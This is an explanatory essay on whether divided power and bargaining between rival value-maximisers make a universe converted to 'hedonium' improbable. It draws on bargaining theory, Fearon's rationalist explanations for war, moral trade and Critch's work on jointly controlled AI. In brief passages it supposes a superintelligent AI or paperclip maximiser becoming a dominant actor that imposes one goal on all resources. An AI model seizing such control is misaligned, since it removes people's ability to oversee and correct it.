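# Does political competition make a world optimised for a single value unlikely?

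## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Single-value optimisation means using most of the resources within reach to produce as much as possible of one thing. In debates about the very long-term future, the resources are planets, stars and eventually galaxies, and the one thing is usually pleasure. Matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible is called hedonium. According to *Hedonium*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopedia, the researcher Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, together with its opposite, dolorium. Utilitronium sometimes means the same as hedonium and sometimes, more broadly, means matter that produces the most of whatever has ultimate value, such as satisfied preferences.

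*Hedonium is AI Alignment*, which advocates a world optimised for wellbeing, describes a universe tiled with devices that each simulate the experience of an enlightened monk at peak bliss. Simple arithmetic explains why the devices are all alike. Suppose a civilisation has a fixed stock of resources and can choose among many designs for minds, where design i yields v_i units of wellbeing per unit of resource. If it gives r_i units of resource to each design i, total wellbeing is the sum of v_i × r_i over all designs. Every unit given to a less efficient design lowers that sum, so the total is highest when the whole stock goes to the most efficient design.

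In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill explains why future technology might make this a real choice. If digital minds are possible, a civilisation could search for the design that makes the best use of resources and run enormous numbers of perfect copies. MacAskill calls the result a monoculture. He thinks almost every existing theory of how to rank populations favours it, and he counts this against the theories.

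Pleasure is the most discussed candidate for the single value, but there are others. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Joe Carlsmith compares utilitarianism with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, and points out that a utilitarian with enough power would in theory also take people apart for their atoms. The utilitarian and the AI are both maximisers. A maximiser ranks outcomes by how much they contain of what it values, and acts to get the highest-ranked one. A consequentialist here is a maximiser whose ranking is a moral one.

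### The argument from politics

A common reply to this picture is that politics would prevent it. A commenter named David made this reply under a post about space colonisation on Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), calling it "sociologically implausible" that humans would ever convert themselves into utilitronium. The reply can be set out as the following argument.

1. Power will stay divided, so that no actor can impose its will on all the others.
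2. Under divided power, maximisers do better by compromising with their rivals than by fighting for everything.
3. Compromise yields a mixed world, in which the resources go to many different ends.

Single-value optimisation is therefore improbable.

This is a composite. The parts come from several writers, most of whom were after something else. People tend to assume the first premise more than they argue for it. A columnist in Splice Today's *A Future World Order*, for example, imagines that any future world authority would have to deal with a wide range of public opinion and that its rise would set off some kind of backlash. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, supplies a mechanism in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Imagine one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first will not spend her early resources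 on happiness while the second expands unchecked. She will gather resources as well, or join with others to stop him, so that she keeps a reasonable share to spend later. Anyone with long-range aims thus has a motive to keep others from taking control. (The same motive gives her a reason to take control herself, if she sees a chance.)

The fullest source for the second premise is Tomasik (2013), *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Brian Tomasik writes mostly about how to reduce suffering, and he advises people who share that aim to bargain. He argues that agents with different values who compete for power can often expect more from an agreement than from a winner-takes-all fight, even if they don't care about each other's goals. He allows for exceptions, mainly agents who value each additional unit of resources more than the last.

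Christiano comes closest to the third premise. If bargaining succeeds, he expects the future to reflect a mixture of humanity's long-term interests. He guesses that this mixture would be worse than a world run on his own values by perhaps a factor of ten, and probably not by a factor of a thousand. This is an estimate of how good the mixture would be by his values, and we can infer little from it about how finely the bargainers would divide the resources. He bases it partly on the view that people's values won't differ very widely after reflection, so someone who expected values to diverge widely could reject the number and accept the rest of his reasoning.

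The conclusion follows less directly than the list suggests. Maximisers may not compromise even when they would do better by compromising. Tomasik himself asks why countries go to war, and why charities on opposite sides of a dispute keep spending money to cancel out each other's work, if a bargain would leave both sides better off. Even if maximisers do compromise, whether this leads to a mixed world depends on what they want, since a very lopsided bargain can still suit everyone who agrees to it.

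### Singletons and dominant actors

A well-known opponent of the first premise is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. The domain must include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation could challenge it. Two singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

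Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions, and suggests that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could give one agency a decisive lead.

Bostrom's estimate counts less against the first premise than it seems to, because his concept of a singleton is so broad. It includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that no other entity can threaten, even one that only guarantees security in the background and that the inhabitants hardly notice. He also includes two cases with no ruler at all. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and he treats those values, together with everyone who holds them, as the "agency". In the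 other, a moral code tells its followers to favour fellow followers. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, the remaining people benefit from joining, and the code becomes universal.

The term "dominant actor" is narrower and useful for the political argument. It means a person, group, state or AI system that can impose its will on all others. A world republic that can overrule any of its members would count, as would a dictator. Universal agreement would not, because nobody in that world could impose anything on people who disagreed. A dominant actor that keeps its position forms a singleton. Divided power means that there is no dominant actor.

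### Who decides, and for what

A singleton is defined by who makes the decisions, and a single-value world by what its resources are used for, so a world could be either, both or neither. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does now.

| | Most resources go to one end | Resources go to many ends |
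|---|---|---|
| **One agency decides** | A superintelligent AI with a classical utilitarian goal converts the reachable galaxies into hedonium | A democratic world republic leaves its inhabitants free to pursue different goals |
| **Many independent powers decide** | Rival colonisers, with no authority over them, each put everything into expanding faster | Several civilisations with different values each develop their own region of space |

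The political argument deals with the top left cell on the grounds that no single agency will be there to decide. The bottom left cell is harder for it to deal with. In the post on Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman imagines a civilisation of "Locusts", who care only about colonising as quickly as possible, next to a civilisation of "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. A universe containing only competing Locust colonies would belong in this cell, because it would have no ruler and no variety. Shulman argues against this possibility. He thinks the Eudaimonians could colonise almost exactly as fast and turn to producing welfare afterwards. The absence of a ruler does not settle whether he is right, which depends on competition and physics.

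Bostrom's case of converging values could go in the top or the bottom row of the table. By his definition it belongs in the top row, because the shared values count as one agency. We place it in the bottom row, based on who can force whom, because the political argument is about force and bargaining. It is then a second way a world without a ruler could end up with one aim.

### Everywhere, or across most resources?

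"Optimised for a single value" can mean that all resources, down to the last planet, are used for one value, or that most are and the rest are left alone. These outcomes are very different at the scale of galaxies, where even a small remainder would be vast.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a society where most people have fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and makes it a utopia by common-sense standards, while the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Both groups get a future very close to the best they could have hoped for, without fighting.

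The majority's share of that world is very small. Tomasik estimates that the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars and that the Virgo Supercluster, which contains it, has about 200 trillion. The majority therefore gets between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent of the supercluster's stars, and a far smaller share of the reachable universe, which extends well beyond the supercluster. If the utilitarians then do what MacAskill thinks their theory recommends, well over 99 per cent of the reachable universe becomes a monoculture. This is not single-value optimisation on the first reading, because a whole galaxy is left out of it, but it is a nearly perfect case on the second. The parties also reached this outcome through exactly the sort of peaceful bargain that the second premise predicts.

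Some enthusiasts for utilitronium have proposed such a deal outright. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes, as an inelegant but workable compromise, a wave of conversion that starts outside the biosphere and spreads outwards. It suggests that everything within our cosmological horizon could become utilitronium except for a "negligible island" of minds. David's comment under Shulman's post allows for a similar division. He called the conversion of ourselves, here on Earth, implausible, but left open what would happen to the inert matter in the rest of the accessible universe. He thought turning that matter into utilitronium looked technically easier than building complicated happy societies there.

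The first reading makes the political argument easy to defend but not very interesting, since one protected planet would be enough to prove it right. The second reading is the one in the definition at the start, and the one that matters to anyone who thinks that twice as much of a good thing is twice as good. Strictly, "most" means more than half. A split of 51 to 49 would not be a clear example of either kind of world, but the cases people argue about are far from an even split.

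The words "one thing" are also imprecise. On MacAskill's own proposal, the Saturation View, near-copies of an experience add less and less value once there are very many of them. An agent who followed this view would maximise according to a single ranking of outcomes, but would fill the galaxies with as wide a range of good experiences as it could. So a single-minded ruler would not necessarily produce a uniform world. Conversely, Forethought's essay on compromise points out that two people could both arrive at classical utilitarianism and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If the galaxies were divided between these two, an outsider would see a universe full of bliss, but each of them might think half of it was wasted.

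### The claim as a probability

Let S stand for single-value optimisation, on the second reading. Let D stand for lasting dominance, meaning that some actor becomes dominant and keeps that position. Either D happens or it does not, so the probability of S splits into two parts:

P(S) = P(D) × P(S given D) + P(not D) × P(S given not D)

The first product covers worlds in which somebody gains lasting control and devotes most resources to one end. The second covers worlds in which nobody gains lasting control but most resources still go to one end. "Not D" includes a dictatorship that conquers the world and later collapses, as well as universal agreement on values.

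Premise 1 of the political argument is the claim that P(D) is low, and premises 2 and 3 together are the claim that P(S given not D) is low. Both claims must be true for the argument to work, because P(S) is at least as large as each of the two products. None of the premises bears on P(S given D), which depends on what a ruler with nothing left to fear would want. That probability is an average over very different rulers, from a machine with one goal to an elected world government.

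These terms are hard to put numbers on. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later reply to Christiano, breaks his reasoning into three premises and a conclusion and ends in what its author calls deep uncertainty. It argues that many factors, a lot of them still unknown, will interact to produce the future, and that there is no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. The same factors affect P(S). The formula is still useful without numbers, because it keeps an argument about one term from being mistaken for an argument about another.

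It also brings out a comparison that the three premises leave implicit. The same equation, rearranged, reads:

P(S) = P(S given not D) + P(D) × [P(S given D) − P(S given not D)]

The difference in square brackets is how much divided power lowers the chance of a single-value world. If rulers with full control would hardly ever devote the galaxies to one end, single-value optimisation might be improbable, but political competition would be only a small part of the reason. If competition forced every coloniser to live like a Locust, while a secure ruler could allow variety, the difference would be negative and divided power would make a single-value world more likely.

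## Why would someone who wants to maximise one thing compromise?

A maximiser who was certain to win would have no reason to share anything. If she might lose, she has to compare a guaranteed share of the resources with a gamble that could bring her everything or nothing. If the guaranteed share is worth more to her than the gamble, accepting it is the better way to maximise, even if she has no sympathy for the other side's aims. Tomasik has strong reservations about space colonisation, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much, and he hopes they will take precautions against future suffering in return.

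In his main example, two movements together control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. The two are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on everything. We can score total victory as 100 for the winner and 0 for the loser. If the sides are equally matched, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each.

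Suppose they negotiate. The welfarists offer to get rid of only 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, and to pick the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They also promise to keep some of every species, and to add lifelike robots and simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. Tomasik assumes each side would rate this package at about 60. Both should take it, because 60 for certain is better than an average of 50.

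### Why the scores can add up to more than 100

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. We can plot the welfarists' score on one axis of a graph and the ecologists' score on the other. A fight gives each side a score equal to its percentage chance of winning, so the possible fights lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). The best available settlements form another line, which economists call the frontier. If the frontier bulges outwards (is concave), some settlement is better for both sides than fighting, whatever the odds.

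Tomasik illustrates this with a formula in which the ecologists' best possible score is 100 − W²/100, where W is the welfarists' score. Raising W from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' best score by 1 point, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers it by 19. The two scores are equal at just under 62, close to the 60 in the story.

A frontier can bulge for two reasons. The first is diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Both movements can satisfy their most important concerns first, so each loses little by giving up the last part of a total victory. The second is that the two sides care about different things. The ecologists mostly want variety and large, majestic animals, while the welfarists want fewer sufferers, so the welfarists would love to be rid of many insects that the ecologists would hardly miss.

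Parties with different priorities can gain from compromise even if their values are linear, meaning that they consider twice as much exactly twice as good. A maker of paperclips needs metal and a maker of happy minds needs energy, so they could trade planets for stars. But if both parties are linear, want exactly the same resources and get nothing from each other's use of them, the frontier is straight. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser in this position would gain nothing from dividing the resources two to one instead of fighting at odds of two to one. This matters because a classical utilitarian who wants as much hedonium as possible also has linear values.

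### The bargaining range

The footnote leaves out the losses from the fight itself. The political scientist James Fearon built his analysis around those losses in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars destroy things, so both sides would be better off reaching the same final result without one. Fearon asked why they fight anyway, and began by working out which settlements both should prefer to war.

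Suppose A and B each value a resource in proportion to how much of it they get, and there is 1 unit of it in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fight does damage worth a to A and b to B. A's expected gain from fighting is then p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b. If they settle instead, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers this to fighting if x is greater than p − a, and B prefers it if x is less than p + b. Both are therefore better off settling on any x between p − a and p + b, which is called the bargaining range.

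In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 if they agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The range is a + b wide whatever the value of p, so a change in the balance of power moves the range up or down without closing it. In a 2025 essay, the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) likewise concludes that power affects which real states gain more from a settlement, but not how likely war is.

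Fearon measures a and b relative to what the sides stand to win. Both could therefore be small even in a war that was ruinous by ordinary standards, if the prize were thousands of galaxies and the damage stayed on one planet. For linear parties competing for such a prize, the range might be very narrow. It would be wider if the war could destroy the prize, for example by killing everyone who might have colonised those galaxies.

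The result rests on three assumptions: that there is some true probability of each side winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they wish. Fearon regards none of them as very demanding. Where a prize seems indivisible, he points out, the parties can pay each other compensation or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts. (Most of his article is about why states nevertheless fail to settle.)

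### A weak party against a strong one

Diminishing returns widen the range of deals both sides would accept, even when fighting wastes no resources. Suppose a weak party has a 10 per cent chance of winning everything, a strong party has a 90 per cent chance, and both value a share x of the resources at √x. Then all of the resources are worth 1, a quarter of them is worth a half, and 1 per cent is worth a tenth.

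If the two fight, the weak side has a 10 per cent chance of getting 1 and otherwise gets nothing, so the fight is worth 0.1 to it. It will accept any share with √x above 0.1, or more than 1 per cent. The fight is worth 0.9 to the strong side, so it needs a share with √x above 0.9, or more than 81 per cent. The bargaining range for the weak side's share therefore runs from 1 to 19 per cent.

If values are linear and fighting uses up no resources, the weak side wants at least 10 per cent and the strong side will concede at most 10 per cent, so neither gains anything by settling. If fighting would use up 5 per cent of the total on each side, both would accept any settlement that gives the weak side between 5 and 15 per cent.

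Compromise can benefit both sides even if only one of them has diminishing returns. Suppose the weak side has a 10 per cent chance of winning and values resources by their square root, while the strong side values them linearly. Even if fighting wasted no resources, both would prefer a deal that gave the weak side between 1 and 10 per cent. Tomasik notes that insurance works this way, because a loss that would be serious for the customer barely matters to the company. He also imagines an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for a second. Her chance of conquering the universe is negligible, but a coalition could give her what she wants using almost none of its resources.

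*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, extends the calculation to nations that value a share x at x^ρ, where ρ = ½ is the square-root case and ρ = 1 the linear one. In its example, one nation has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and each nation loses a fifth of the value of total victory by fighting, whoever wins. Both nations prefer a settlement to war if it gives the first nation between 4 and 84 per cent in the square-root case, or between 20 and 60 per cent in the linear case. If ρ is far enough above 1, no settlement is better than war for both nations.

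A linear party also values a guaranteed 10 per cent of the galaxies the same as a 10 per cent chance of getting all of them. Two linear parties that wanted to avoid the losses of war could therefore draw lots, with the odds set at nine to one, and leave everything to the winner. Both would prefer this peaceful compromise to fighting, but it would not produce a mixed world, even though power was divided when they made it.

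### Which settlement?

The best-known rule for choosing a point in the range from 1 to 19 per cent is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party's gain from a settlement is how much better it does than it would expect to do if they failed to agree. The solution is the settlement for which the product of the two gains is largest. Because the gains are multiplied, the answer doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures value, which is useful when there is no obvious unit for comparing bliss with paperclips.

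In the square-root case the fallbacks are 0.1 and 0.9, so the rule gives the x that maximises (√x − 0.1) × (√(1 − x) − 0.9).

| Weak side's share | Weak side's gain | Strong side's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.124 | 0.075 | 0.0092 |
| 8.4% | 0.190 | 0.057 | 0.0108 |
| 10% | 0.216 | 0.049 | 0.0105 |
| 15% | 0.287 | 0.022 | 0.0063 |
| 19% | 0.336 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the two sides' gains is largest when the weak side gets about 8.4 per cent of the resources. This is slightly less than its 10 per cent chance of winning, yet the settlement is worth nearly three times as much to it as the fight (0.29 against 0.1). For the strong side, the value rises from 0.9 to 0.957. The weak side's share is below 10 per cent because the strong side would gain so little if the weak side got the full 10 per cent. Starting from that split, moving one percentage point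 of the resources to the strong side cuts the weak side's gain by about 7 per cent and raises the strong side's by about 11 per cent, so the product rises.

For linear parties that both suffer losses from fighting, the rule picks the middle of the range, p + (b − a)/2. If their losses are equal, the weak side gets 10 per cent. If the weak side's losses were only 2 per cent and the strong side's were 8 per cent, the weak side would get 13 per cent. A party can improve its terms by becoming more likely to win or better able to bear a war, and neither depends on the merits of its cause.

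Tomasik accepts that compromises are weighted by power and writes that "might makes right". On his curve for the ecologists and the welfarists, even odds lead to a Nash settlement of about 61 for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, he calculates that the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists 88.

He adds the qualification that a party can have leverage without strength. Suppose someone invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The staple maximiser can then offer to include paperclips in return for a larger share, even though it is no more likely to win a war than before.

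A fair division would often look very different. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a rule for two parties in conflict, such as the rival Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus. For each consul, they score every policy by the fraction of all possible policies that he likes no better, and then choose the policy whose lower of the two scores is highest. If two parties want to divide a single resource, this rule gives them half each, regardless of who would win a fight. The strong side in the worked case would refuse, because half the resources are worth 0.71 to it and it can expect 0.9 by walking away. Echenique and Núñez have in mind an arbitrator, such as the Roman senate, who can make both parties follow the procedure. Without one, appeals to fairness can't get a party to accept less than it expects from walking away.

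Nash's rule is not the only candidate, so it is easy to read too much into a figure like 8.4 per cent. Every division in the range is stable in the sense that neither side can do better by changing its demand alone. A side that asks for less gets less, and a side that asks for more ruins the deal. Another objection is that the rule ignores power. *Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post about a galaxy-spanning republic and a slug that owns at most one leaf, points out that Nash's formula would give the same answer even if one party controlled nothing. This objection has little force in the cases above, because the parties' chances of winning determine their fallbacks.

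### Moral trade

The parties so far have divided a prize, but people with different moral views can also gain by exchanging favours. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade in *Moral Trade* (2015). In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Neither changes the other's mind, but they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to poverty charities. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

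People who disagree completely about an issue can still trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. They agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, since both think well of Oxfam and their donations would have cancelled out. The deal can still make sense if each is somewhat optimistic about their own side. If each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each thinks the two original donations together do as much good as $500 to their own side. Both should still prefer Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

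A few real examples exist. Ord describes websites that helped Americans in different states swap votes in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. He also describes Repledge, a 2012 website that was meant to cancel out donations to the two main parties but closed before it had made any trades. His most familiar case is an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for one policy she cares about deeply. The terms she can get depend on how badly the government needs her vote.

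### Dealing with the same people again

Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating steak when she is away. Each would do best by cheating while the other kept the bargain, but if both reason like this, the bargain collapses and both are worse off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Ord thinks it is especially awkward for consequentialists. If nobody can enforce the deal and cheating won't damage the cheater's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that keeping it would be wrong, because the resources could do more good elsewhere, so someone who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong makes a safer partner.

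Repeated dealings make it easier for two sides to keep a deal. Suppose that keeping it is worth 2 units a year to each side, and that a side which cheats gets 3 units that year and nothing afterwards, because the other side walks away. Let q be the probability, each year, that the relationship will last another year. Keeping the deal is then worth 2 + 2q + 2q² + ... = 2/(1 − q), which is more than 3 whenever q is above one third. So even a party with no scruples will keep its word if it thinks the relationship is likely enough to last. This depends on neither side knowing which year will be the last, because if both knew, each would cheat in that year.

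Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The successful strategies never cheated first, punished cheating, and resumed cooperating when the other player did, all without an authority to enforce cooperation. Tomasik takes this as a reason for people who want to reduce suffering to offer cooperation first and withdraw it if others don't reciprocate. He describes the race for the first artificial general intelligence as a one-shot dilemma, though he notes that the competitors would face many smaller choices between cooperating and cheating along the way.

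### Merging into a single agent

Two parties who don't want to rely on each other's promises could build one agent to act for both. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considers two nations that must choose between racing to build separate AI systems and building one together. He asks which policies for the joint system are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one nation without being worse for the other.

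If the nations have the same beliefs about the world, the joint system should give each nation's values a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum, according to an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch proved that if their beliefs differ, the weights should change as the system makes observations. The system should start with some pair of weights and multiply each nation's weight by the probability that nation assigned to what the system has since observed, so the nation that predicts better gains influence.

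He illustrates this with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet. No robot with fixed weights could carry it out, but one with shifting weights easily can. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour. A second observation that supported her predictions over Bob's as strongly would make it 81 to one, and a third 729 to one.

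A compromise that starts out balanced can therefore end up serving almost entirely one party, even though both agreed to it at the outset. Linear values make this more extreme. In the cake example, Alice needs more than two thirds of the weight before she gets the whole cake, because the second half is worth less to her than the first. Suppose instead that she and Bob value cake in proportion to its size, and that each thinks their own colour is only 51 per cent likely. Each expects 0.51 of a cake from the bet and 0.50 from cutting the cake in half, so they will stake the whole cake. By the same logic, two linear maximisers who disagreed even slightly about some observable fact would each expect to do better by staking all the galaxies on it.

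Whether anyone would be in this position depends on how long such disagreements last. The theorem assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes but doesn't change its own beliefs in response. Tomasik expects very rational agents to treat each other's opinions as evidence and to have few lasting disagreements about facts. If he is right, the weights would hardly change.

The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch observes that a system that served one nation and ignored the other would be Pareto optimal too, so the two sides have to bargain over the weights, and each side's fallback again affects the result. Both sides may also have reasons to misstate their beliefs and fallbacks. In a second paper on the same result, *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) suggest that contracts which settle bets openly could make negotiations more successful,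 provided the parties are still willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. The side that lost would have much less reason to do so.

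## When does compromise fail?

Some writers on the long-term future expect compromise to prevail. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that because compromise and cooperation usually seem to benefit everyone involved, future agents will develop good tools for coordination and use them often. They add that avoiding extinction takes a lot of coordination, so a civilisation that survives long enough to colonise space should be good at it.

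The point about survival does little to show that power would stay divided, since a civilisation would also be well coordinated if one party had defeated all the others. A familiar reply from game theory to the point about benefits is that rational parties can miss out on very large gains even when they would all prefer some deal. In the case of war, Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The parties may have private information and a motive to bluff, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

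### Private information and bluffing

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost A 10, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. If the cost to B is 10, fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to B, so B will let A take up to 60 without a fight. If the cost is 40, fighting is worth only 10 to B, so B will let A take up to 90.

If A thinks these costs are equally likely, it can demand 60 and be sure of getting it, or demand 90 with an even chance of success. If B fights, A can expect 50 − 10 = 40, so demanding 90 yields (90 + 40)/2 = 65 on average, which is more than 60. A therefore demands 90 and runs an even risk of a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

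The numbers are made up, but Fearon shows that a party that isn't too afraid of war will generally take some risk of this kind. A can't learn B's costs by asking, because B wants A to believe they are low, whatever the truth, so that A will demand less. B can be more convincing by doing something a less determined party wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but this works only because it makes war more likely.

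Fearon's main example is the crisis of July 1914. Germany's leaders had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and the Russian foreign minister warned them that Russia would not tolerate it. Germany's leaders discounted the warning because Russia had an obvious motive to give it even if it didn't mean to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hid Germany's intentions from Britain because he didn't want his country to look like the aggressor. He avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with its proposals for mediation. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was hard for Austria and Germany to back down.

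Compromise can fail when telling the truth would weaken a party's position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, and Russia's misplaced confidence led it to reject Japan's repeated offers of compromise. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

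Something similar may happen in peaceful politics. Tomasik suggests several reasons why charities on opposite sides of an issue don't agree to withhold spending that would cancel out. For example, each may overrate its own effectiveness, or the less effective one may not want to admit that it is less effective by withholding more money than the other.

Private information makes war possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Better information would prevent many failures of compromise. Two rational parties with the same information should agree about their chances of winning, so maximisers who could inspect each other's forces and plans might settle quickly, provided that the inspection gave neither a military advantage.

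However, some conflicts persist when the two sides have little left to learn about each other. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that the sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten. He also argues that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about him. A few days before war broke out in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him".

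### Stakes that the parties can't or won't divide

The immediate cause of the Franco-Prussian War was a dispute about which prince should take the Spanish throne, which couldn't be divided. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that they often do. Most disputes involve several issues, and states can add money to the bargain. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If such deals have become harder since the rise of nationalism, the obstacle is domestic politics rather than the land being indivisible.

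Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes never explain a war by themselves, because both sides should prefer drawing lots to a war with the same odds. But the loser of the lottery has an army and could still fight. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which arbitration would be cheaper than going to court, but is of little use if the loser can ignore the result or sue anyway.

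People also treat some things as indivisible because they hold them sacred. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, and he refers to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on such trade-offs. The usual examples are abortion and holy places, though he notes the same attitude has appeared over Iran's nuclear programme. Powell cites research by Hassner, who argues that as a territorial dispute drags on, people come to see the territory as indivisible.

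People seem more willing to give up a sacred value in return for another sacred value than for money, and Tomasik concludes that compromise with them is possible but requires offering more than one kind of thing. A strict maximiser would not share this reluctance, but it might have to bargain with people who do. If they regarded the stars as sacred, a utilitarian who offered to buy most of the stars might be less welcome than one who offered to protect something else they revered.

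### Increasing returns

Tomasik's main exception is an agent with increasing returns, such as someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If she turned half of all matter into one brain, she would get only a quarter of the value of using all of it, so she would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guarantee of half.

Suppose that a weak side has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, a strong side has a 90 per cent chance, and both value a share x of the resources at x². Fighting uses up no resources, and the winner takes them all. Fighting is then worth 0.1 to the weak side, which needs a share of at least 32 per cent to do as well by compromising. It is worth 0.9 to the strong side, which needs at least 95 per cent and so will offer at most 5 per cent. No split satisfies both sides, and each would rather fight than accept the other's terms.

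The losses from war would have to be large for both sides to accept a compromise. If each side lost 9 per cent of the value of total victory by fighting, the weak side would accept 10 per cent of the resources, and the strong side would be just willing to give up that much. Fighting would then be worth only 1 per cent of the value of total victory to the weak side, down from 10 per cent without those losses.

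It also matters which side has increasing returns. If only the strong side does, and the weak side values resources by their square root, both will accept any deal that gives the weak side between 1 and 5 per cent. If only the weak side does, it still demands 32 per cent, but a strong side with square-root values will concede at most 19. A weak side with increasing returns can therefore prevent a compromise even when the strong side is cautious.

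The two sides could still draw lots if they trusted each other to accept the result, but one of them would end up with everything.

Tomasik thinks that agents of this type are rare, though he advises caution about the possibility. Fearon similarly thinks that political leaders generally don't have such preferences, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. He compares a leader who does have them to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets until he can expect to lose his state and his regime. Both judgements are about agents that exist now. Forethought argues that when people become extremely rich, they will use most of their resources for whichever of their preferences have returns that diminish most slowly, or even increase. If so, a preference that hardly affects anyone's behaviour today could matter much more when people are dividing up galaxies.

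### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings help people keep many other bargains, but not this one, because a dead man can't retaliate.

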